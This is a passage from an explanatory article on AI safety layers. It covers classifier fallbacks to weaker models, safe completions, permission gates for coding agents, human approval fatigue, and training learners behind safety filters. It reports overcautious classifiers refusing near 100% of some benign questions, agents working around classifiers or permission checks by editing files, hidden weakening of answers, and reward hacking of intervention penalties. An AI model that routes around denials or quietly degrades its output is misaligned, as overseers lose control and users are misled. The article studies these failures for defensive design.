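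Guards are less accurate when they check an answer before it is finished. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful answers that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right (1 is perfect). One version of Qwen3Guard fell from 0.93 on finished answers to 0.88 on unfinished ones in one test set, and from 0.86 to 0.79 in another. Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.92 to 0.85 and from 0.84 to 0.74. A score of 0.79 could mean that the guard misses 21% of harmful answers and that 21% of its flags are wrong. In real traffic, where harmful answers are much rarer than in a test set, a far larger share of the flags would be wrong.

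An unfinished answer may have broken no rule yet still be on course to cause harm, like the car 20 m from the obstacle. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast such harm. The researchers had a model continue partial answers, scored the continuations with another guard, and trained their own guard to predict the result from the partial answer alone. Their guard also doesn't act on momentary alarms, much as hysteresis keeps a braking system from rapidly switching on and off.

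### Passing the request to a weaker model

A refusal leaves the user without an answer, so a safety layer that often intervenes wrongly needs a better fallback. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it considered too capable in cybersecurity and biology to offer without restrictions. When separate classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. For software developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the default is to block the request and give a reason, but they can turn the fallback on, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

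The arrangement resembles Simplex, with the older model, Opus 4.8, as the trusted controller. But nobody has proved Opus 4.8 safe. It is safer only because it is less able to help with an attack, so the method suits dangers that grow with a model's capability. The method would do little against requests for insults or someone's home address, since a weaker model can supply those too.

When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to evade the classifiers. With the fallback on, Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 in these areas, so the remaining danger is roughly what that older model already posed.

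The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but much more often on some subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. So Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after a classifier flagged them. Exam questions like these pose little danger, so nearly all of those interventions were probably unnecessary, but they did almost no harm because Opus 4.8 answered instead.

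The fallback reduces performance more on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the classifiers diverted some of the work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of the fallback's effect.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic said it had deliberately drawn the original boundary too wide, to include a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. This margin works like the buffer a car keeps in front of an obstacle, and a more precise classifier needs less of it. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both good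 and bad uses). But it gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened protection. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

The safety layer still limited professional biologists. Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for drug development, because the layer would still send many questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Vetted organisations can use the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, so the right to overrule the layer depends on who the user is rather than how hard they insist.

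### Giving a limited but useful answer

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. This behavior is trained into the model, so nothing outside the model checks the result, but a supervising layer could use the same kind of answer as its fallback.

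After learning from examples, the model practises, and two automatic graders score each answer from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

The scores below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Answer to a dual-use question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
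| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the graders added the scores, full instructions would earn 1 and a bare refusal 1.1, so the model would learn little about which to prefer. Multiplying them gives a seriously unsafe answer a score of zero, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal a score close to zero. The third answer still scores higher than the second, even though it breaks the policy. The paper describes the aim as strict adherence to safety constraints, but the product works more like slack in an optimising filter, which penalises a violation without forbidding it.

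To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and on malicious prompts they scored more than one point higher on a scale of 1 to 4. Part of that difference comes from the scale itself, which gives a hard refusal 1 point and general safety education 2.

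Human reviewers compared answers from the safe-completion and refusal versions to prompts about illegal or dangerous activities, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Partial answers also changed how bad the failures were. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the researchers rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so safe completions may not explain the whole difference. However, the controlled pair differed in the same direction on the wider set of prompts, and human reviewers judged a third fewer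 of the safe-completion model's answers clearly unsafe.

A partial answer makes sense when only part of the full answer is harmful. If the general explanation is widely available in textbooks and only the quantities and troubleshooting tips are dangerous, leaving those out removes most of the harm and little of the usefulness. In this case the loss curve bends upward, which favours a partial override. No part of a password or a stalking victim's address is harmless to reveal, so the layer should withhold it completely.

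### Classifying answers into more than two levels

Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. If the safety layer can only block text or let it through, the middle level just lets each customer choose a threshold. For example, a homework app for children can block controversial answers, and a forum for adults can allow them. The three levels allow staged intervention only if the layer has a third response, such as a weaker model or a general answer. The layer can use that response on weaker evidence than blocking requires, because a mistake does less harm.

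OpenAI's policy on illegal activity has a middle category between a full answer and a refusal. The model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but may not give usable instructions. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even the broad description, so the degree of restriction depends on both the content of the answer and the user's stated intention. Anthropic's account of its biology classifier distinguishes four kinds of content, from clearly harmful to clearly harmless, but flagged requests from three of them get the same fallback.

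### Changing token probabilities or activations

Finer control is possible while the model is writing. A language model gives every possible next token a score, then picks one at random, with higher scores more likely. A layer can add a second score for safety. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use this rule:

probability of a token ∝ exp[(model's score + β × safety score) / T].

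The constant β sets the weight of the safety score, and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. Suppose a risky token has a model score of 2 and a safety score of −1, the only alternative has a model score of 0 and a safety score of +1, and T is 1.

| β | Probability of the risky token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 2% |

Like the random choice between commands described earlier, this avoids unsafe averages. But adding a score never reduces a risky token's probability to zero, so to guarantee safety the layer has to rule out any token whose risk crosses a limit. The safety score also has to account for what could follow, since harmless tokens can begin a harmful sentence. Pandya and colleagues use the combined scores only after their monitor triggers an intervention. The base model's scores then keep the fallback's sentences readable, while the safety scores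 determine what those sentences recommend.

Another method changes the activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Adding a fixed set of numbers to them, called a steering vector, can make the model's text more cautious or move it to another subject. SafeSteer steers the model towards safe content chosen for each category of harm. The later *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but makes it give users an explanation and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

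Anthropic briefly used such methods in a product. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the first version of the model's system card, which described hidden limits on requests about building frontier language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but an altered prompt, a steering vector or light retraining would make its answers less effective. AI researchers objected, and Fortune (2026) reported within two days of the launch that Anthropic would replace the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

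Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes a real trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. The company concluded that it had chosen wrongly and apologised. A driver can feel the brakes come on, but someone who gets a quietly weakened answer cannot tell it from the model's best work, so they may rely on it and cannot report the mistake if the layer was wrong. Users therefore need to be told when text has been partially overridden, whereas a refusal is obvious without a notice.

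### When an agent cannot simply stop

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, buying things or steering a vehicle. Refusing is a poor fallback for an agent controlling something that keeps moving. Pandya and colleagues built a layer called ReGuard (from "recovery guardrail") that learns what to do instead of refusing.

In their main test, a language model drives a simulated vehicle through a field of obstacles. It receives a text description of the vehicle's position, heading and surroundings, and chooses between left, straight on and right. A run fails if the vehicle hits something or leaves the road. ReGuard gives each choice a score:

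score of an action = the smaller of (the distance to the nearest hazard after the action) and (the best score available from there).

ReGuard scores actions using the safety value behind last-resort switching, but learns it from text and slightly discounts the distant future to help training converge. It passes an action with a positive score and otherwise substitutes the highest-scoring action. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model to estimate the scores from simulated outcomes, so the monitor and the fallback come from the same network.

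They first let each fallback drive the whole way.

| Fallback | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with exact positions from the simulator | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted, trained on the choices of the one above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard, text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted, trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
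| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the fallback that had exact positions, and far better than general models many times its size. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning nearly off, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The second row shows that a short-sighted method can work if its teacher already knows the right answers, although a designer who had such a teacher would have little need for the student.

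The researchers then used the layers as intended, to supervise three other language models that drove the vehicle. A stop-only guard, modelled on Llama Guard, had the lowest failure rate because it ended each run before the crash. It added no successes, since a run that ends early never reaches the goal. A real car at speed also has no equivalent to ending the run. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers, without retraining.

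Adding a fallback to the stop-only guard barely helped, even when the fallback was the short-sighted one, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. The guard's monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so by the time it raised the alarm, the crash was often unavoidable. A good monitor and a good fallback can fail together if the monitor does not raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to work.

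A serious weakness of ReGuard's monitor was that it let through 44% of the actions from which its fallback could not have recovered (a true negative rate of 0.56). It rejected only about 1% of safe actions. The monitor had learned to overestimate the fallback's ability to recover. To compensate, a designer could raise the passing score above zero, but this would cause more unnecessary interventions.

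The second test used a shopping agent that had to get a cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. Here too, an agent can make the goal unreachable before it breaks any rule. If a cart holds $120 of goods and the five most expensive items cost $15 each, removing those five leaves $45. But if the agent removes a $2 item first, its four remaining removals can only bring the total down to $58. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o with no special training, while smaller models succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, the difference may be luck, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a general model can sometimes be an adequate fallback for a familiar task.

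In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. When it gave advice only for intended actions that scored too low, the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its suggestion in capitals. The researchers supplied the right manoeuvre, so ReGuard only had to find words that the driver would act on.

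All of this depends on a simulator that can show the layer thousands of failures and their causes. Pandya and colleagues name this dependence as their main limitation, along with each guardrail's single fixed definition of safety. It is easy to write a simulator of a planar vehicle or a shopping cart, but nobody has one that reliably predicts what a stranger will do with an answer about virology or what a command will do to a company's servers.

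### Permission rules for agents

Deployed agents therefore rely mostly on permission rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then pass low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone.

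A layer can also amend an action. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that runs just before each tool call and can allow, deny or rewrite the call. For example, a rule could change a permanent deletion to a move to the recycle bin. This is about as close as an agent's layer gets to minimal modification, and it works because somebody has identified a reversible action that serves the same purpose.

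Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information pass automatically, and so do edits to files inside the project, which a programmer can usually undo. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking. If that check flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action and reconsiders whether to block it.

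| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed, from real sessions | Attempted data leaks missed, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts false alarms from about 850 in 10,000 to 40, but roughly triples the misses. Both checks use the same model and the same input, so their errors are not independent. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

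When the layer blocks an action, it returns the denial with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the layer stops the agent and calls a person. With this approach, the designer does not have to write a fallback for every action, but it relies on the agent to respect the denial. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for alternative paths, so it is unclear what a user has forbidden by choosing "deny". In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic has recorded a later model working around classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task.

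*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found much higher miss rates. It gave auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The layer missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all actions that changed anything were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. When the command they expected was unavailable, agents often edited a file instead, which had the same effect. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly blocked 31.9% of those that did not.

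These figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were designed to be difficult and ordinary work is mostly unambiguous, but they show that the 17% applies only to the kind of action Anthropic had collected. The file edits also matter to anyone who writes permission rules, because a rule that covers commands but not edits controls only one of the ways to cause the same damage.

### Whether people read what they approve

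The alternative to a classifier is to ask the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts concern routine commands and deserve approval, so the high rate alone does not prove carelessness. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command.

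The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that auto mode had missed, so a person checking alongside auto mode's classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

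Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company also found that serious unrequested actions were less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

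Other evidence supports the idea that prompts wear people out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off.

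*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the usual ways to reduce permission prompts involve trusting the agent more. For example, if a user clicks "always allow" for a harmless command, the same permission may later cover a harmful one.

Letting users write the rules in advance did badly in a trial reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the trial, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another decided only on the ten that a model referred to them, which included all seven oversteps. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of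 four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| The user, for actions that a model refers | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until an action came up. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. The difference between these two groups remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the second and third groups did not. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The rules did not reliably save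 time either, once the time spent writing them was included.

When Yan's participants had to approve each action, they blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. Anthropic's testers blocked under 14% of dangerous commands, even though a destructive command is a much more serious fault than buying an unrequested $12 insurance policy. The approval prompts may explain the difference. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them concerned something the user had not asked for. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

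Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Showing reviewers fewer prompts would not be enough to make that review reliable, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each prompt would also have to explain what the command will do.

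## Training a model whose outputs are overridden

Many models that work behind a safety layer are trained with reinforcement learning. The model tries an action, receives a reward that depends on the result, and adjusts to get more reward. If the layer is on during training, the result comes from the action the layer allowed or substituted, which is not always the one the model proposed.

Suppose a model is trained to drive the example car, with a reward for distance covered and a large penalty for crashing. If a safety layer always brakes in time, the model never receives the penalty, so it may learn to press the accelerator all the way to the obstacle. It would then drive safely only while the layer is on. The racing study found no clear evidence that human drivers come to depend on a filter in this way, but several studies have found that trained models do.

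If a model trains in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, the designer can avoid the problem of overridden outputs by turning the safety layer off. A model that learns on a real machine needs the layer on. The designer then has to decide whether to record the model's original action or the layer's changed version, and whether to reduce the reward when the layer intervenes.

### Replacing, moving or removing unsafe actions

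*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods for keeping a learner safe by how they handle unsafe actions. Replacement substitutes a safe action, either a fixed fallback or one picked at random. Projection moves the action to the nearest safe one, which is the same as minimal modification. Masking removes unsafe actions before the model chooses.

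At 45 m and 20 m/s, the layer with γ = 0.5 requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more. Suppose the engine can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s².

| Method | Model requests +2 | Model requests 0 | Model requests −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −8 | −8 | −5 |
| Projection | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Masking | −4 | −4.8 | −6.8 |

The masking row rescales the whole range of requests, from −8 to +2, to fit the safe range, from −8 to −4. Krasowski and colleagues proposed this method for continuous controls. They assume that the two ranges share a centre, which the car's do not, but the arithmetic still works for one pedal. Different requests still lead to different outputs, but the method also changes requests that were already safe.

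Masking is simpler when the model chooses from a short list. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) masks risky moves in a small grid world with lava. The masked model earned high rewards early and seldom touched the lava. The unmasked model also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

### When two requests have the same result

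Projection changes requests of 0 and +2 m/s² to the same value, −4 m/s². The car slows by the same amount and earns the same reward in both cases, so the learner gets no signal that 0 was closer to a safe choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Replacing the requests with full braking has the same effect.

The damage depends on how the programmer connects the layer to the learner. Programmers usually treat the layer as part of the environment. A second network, the critic, then learns to predict the reward that follows each request, and the model moves towards requests with higher predictions. A perfect critic would predict the same value for every request above −4, which would give the model no direction to move in. Real critics make errors, so their predictions may differ between these requests, and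 the model would then move towards the higher ones.

The alternative is to treat the layer as part of the model and calculate how a change in the request changes the executed action. For the car, the executed acceleration is the smaller of the request and −4, so changing the request has no effect while it stays above −4. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches on four simulated tasks. When the learning algorithm output a single action rather than a range of probabilities, several training runs of the second approach never converged, while the first approach did not have this problem.

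The usual remedy is to deduct a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervenes. It can be a fixed amount, or it can grow with the square of the correction:

penalty = w × (request − executed action)².

With the weight w set to 0.1, the car's requests cost this much:

| Request | Executed | Fixed penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −4 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 0 | −4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| −3 | −4 | 1 | 0.1 |
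| −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed penalty separates safe requests from unsafe ones but is the same for 0 and +2. The squared penalty shrinks as the request moves from +2 down to −4, so the learner can tell which direction to move.

### What the penalties cost

A penalty changes the model's objective. The layer with γ = 0.5 overrides the driver who would have started braking at 52 m and stopped safely, so a penalty counts that safe plan as an error. A model trained this way learns to brake as early as the layer requires, and will keep doing so even if the designer later installs a less cautious layer. The penalty also doesn't apply to dangerous requests that the monitor misses, so a model can lower its penalties by learning to make those requests. Krasowski and colleagues mention this kind of reward hacking as a way the method could fail.

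The penalty's weight is hard to choose. In Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum task, larger weights made performance much worse. In a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles, the penalty slightly lowered the performance of one of the two learning algorithms. Markgraf and colleagues compared methods using the best of four weights for each task, so a designer who has to guess the weight should expect somewhat worse performance.

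When the layer is part of the model, a reward penalty cannot restore the missing slope, so researchers add the size of the correction directly to the quantity that training minimises. This pushes the car's request towards −4 but no further, even if −5 would be better, and does not account for corrections that the action will cause later. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic that predicts all future corrections. This can move the model well inside the safe range. It did better than the simpler method in the three tasks where safety and performance mostly align, but worse in the navigation task. With either method, calculating the layer's effect made training take 3 to 12 times as long.

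### Which action to record

If the layer changes a request of +2 to −4, the designer can record the request, the request with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalized request and the executed action. Recording only the executed action correctly links the result to the −4 that produced it, but leaves the request of +2 out of the data, so the model never learns that the request was bad.

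Krasowski and colleagues tested these options and the three methods on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten random starting points each. Every method kept the machine safe, while the unprotected models continued to break the limits even after they had stopped improving. In the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the permitted range, so the model repeatedly tries edge actions, each of which may leave it fewer safe choices at the next step.

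Recording the request with a penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, and beat the average of the unprotected models. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because a replaced action is often one the model would rarely choose. Some algorithms, including the widely used PPO, assume the data come from the model's current behaviour.

Both tasks reward staying near the middle of the safe set, where safety and performance do not conflict. The ranking may not hold for a racing car, which has to stay close to the edge of that set.

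### Turning the layer off after training

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for dependence directly. They trained 880 models to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, then tested each one with the layer on and off. These are the docking results for PPO with a layer that simulates its fallback and switches to it:

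| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the models succeeded every time with or without the layer. Whether a model became dependent on the layer was partly luck, because among models with identical settings but different random starting points, some became dependent and others did not. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

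A model can also depend on the safety layer even if its success rate barely drops when the layer is off. In a two-dimensional docking task with a layer that switched according to a stored formula, models trained without a penalty docked 85% of the time with the layer on and 83% with it off. But with the layer off, they broke the speed limits in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Models trained with the penalty did so in about 1 step out of 703.

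Recording the executed action failed completely in this set-up. No PPO model docked, and the layer had to intervene at practically every step.

Hamilton and colleagues also found that switching at the last moment trained better models than minimal modification did. They suggest that a late switch lets the model explore more and collect more varied data. This fits Krasowski and colleagues' preference for replacement. Across all the experiments, though, the most reliable method was to train without the layer and penalize the model for breaking the limits. Hamilton and colleagues recommend using the layer with a penalty when training itself has to be safe.

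In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) later separated the effects of the layer from those of the penalty. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. The layer was a minimal-modification filter.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
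| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter turned off, the model trained with the filter alone did worse than the one trained with no protection. The penalty accounted for nearly all of the ability to succeed without the filter. Adding the filter to the penalty during training raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The filter did prevent collisions during training and made learning faster. It also seems to have helped when training included random disturbances to the robot's motion. In that case, success without a filter was 91.7% for the model trained with both and 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

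Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both, and ran the real robot without a filter. It steered round obstacles when following its commands would have led to a collision, and climbed 30 cm steps on which a robot trained without their method stumbled. They argue that noisy sensors make it difficult to run a filter on such a robot. Where a filter can run, their results are a good reason to keep it, because turning it off raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

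### Keeping the layer on

A model's dependence on the layer does no harm as long as the layer stays on and works. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers the filtered action, so it no longer holds for a model trained behind a layer once that layer is removed.

The remaining worry is that the layer lowers the model's performance. Hsu and colleagues noted that a controller behind a perfect filter can match the best safe controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can learn to do so by training behind that filter, provided the filter stays on afterwards. The filter passes every safe action unchanged, so every safe way of doing the task remains available. Any algorithm that would converge on an ordinary problem of this type also converges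 with the filter on, with no penalty and no knowledge of the filter. In the paper's experiments on a standard set of simulated tasks, the filtered models never broke a limit during training and finished performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

The theorem is about where learning ends, not how long it takes, so it does not conflict with the lost signal in the car example. An algorithm that gets stuck on a flat stretch does not meet the theorem's condition.

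A cautious filter does not meet it either. At 45 m, the layer with γ = 0.5 rejects braking at 1 m/s², although the car could safely hold its speed until 25 m. A model trained behind this layer can never learn to brake late.

Two later methods build on the idea. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and trains the model through a learned filter. It proves a similar result for a perfect filter, but notes that the learned filter is only approximate, so the proof does not cover the deployed controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a touchdown game, says that using the same filter during and after training is critical. The model then experiences the disadvantage of being overridden and learns tactics that avoid needless interventions.

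*Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the override and the penalty, and results got worse on all three of its control tasks. A reward for stability did not make up the difference. Because the paper removed the override and the penalty together, its test cannot show which one mattered.

### Correcting a robot without taking over

People can also do the overriding. When a robot trained to copy recorded demonstrations makes a small error, it reaches situations that no demonstration covers. A common fix is to have a person watch the robot work, take over when it goes wrong, and add the correction to its training data. In the standard method, HG-DAgger, the person takes over completely, while *BlenDAgger* uses a weighted mix of the person's and the robot's commands.

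The robot's share α depends on how well the two commands agree in direction (S, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle), the robot's confidence (C, from 0 to 1) and how hard the person pushes the control (M, from 0 to 1). Confidence is high when the current camera view resembles the training data. The target share is

α = f(S) × f(C), where f(w) = 1 / (1 + exp[−10(w − M − 0.5)]).

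The robot calculates this separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and averages each new value with the previous one so that control does not jump. The formula gives these shares:

| Direction of the commands | Robot's confidence | Person's push | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.9 | Gentle (0.2) | 84% |
| Same | 0.5 | Gentle (0.2) | 11% |
| Right angle | 0.9 | Gentle (0.2) | Under 1% |
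| Same | 0.9 | Hard (0.8) | Under 1% |

The person can therefore take almost full control by pushing hard. In practice the robot's share averaged about half during corrections.

Two of the researchers gave the corrections on five tasks, in five rounds with retraining after each. The robots then worked alone.

| Task | Success after full takeover | Success after shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 40% | 70% |
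| Scooping almonds into a bag (real robot) | 15% | 50% |
| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |
| Moving an object to a cabinet (simulated) | About 90% | About 90% |

The real robots made only 20 attempts per test, so the almond result is 10 successes against 3, and the true gaps could be much smaller or larger. But shared control was ahead in every round on both real tasks, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

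The researchers think that shared control produces better training data. Under shared control, the robot's commands changed 57% less abruptly when a correction began or ended, and its movements during corrections stayed closer to those it had already learned. After a full takeover, the robot has to learn from a sudden jump to someone else's way of moving.

Sharing control at all mattered more than the exact weighting rule. After three rounds on the coffee task, robots trained with full takeover succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 15% for those trained with a fixed half-and-half mix and 27% for those trained with the full rule. But with the fixed mix, a person needed 1.15 seconds to get the robot to follow their command closely, compared with 0.2 seconds with the full rule.

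The coffee task also tested which action to record. Training on the mixed command that the robot had executed gave success rates of 8%, 15% and 27% over the three rounds, while training on the person's command alone gave 0%, 5% and 23%. The gap in the last round is within the usual variation between training runs, but the first two rounds favour the executed command. That choice failed badly for spacecraft docking. The difference between the two tasks makes sense because an imitating robot copies whatever the data contain, while PPO needs data on what its own proposals led to.

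Fourteen people with little experience of robots also tried both methods on the real tasks. With shared control, they finished faster and spent less time intervening, but they did not find it less work, and the evidence was against any difference in how smooth it felt. Robots trained on their corrections improved less than those trained on the researchers' corrections. Shared control still produced the better robot in three of four comparisons. On the almond task, the robot trained on the novices' full takeovers could not complete the task.

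## Finding and limiting faults in the safety layer

A fault in the safety layer can cause the kind of harm the layer exists to prevent. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, an automatic system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

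### How MCAS worked against the pilots

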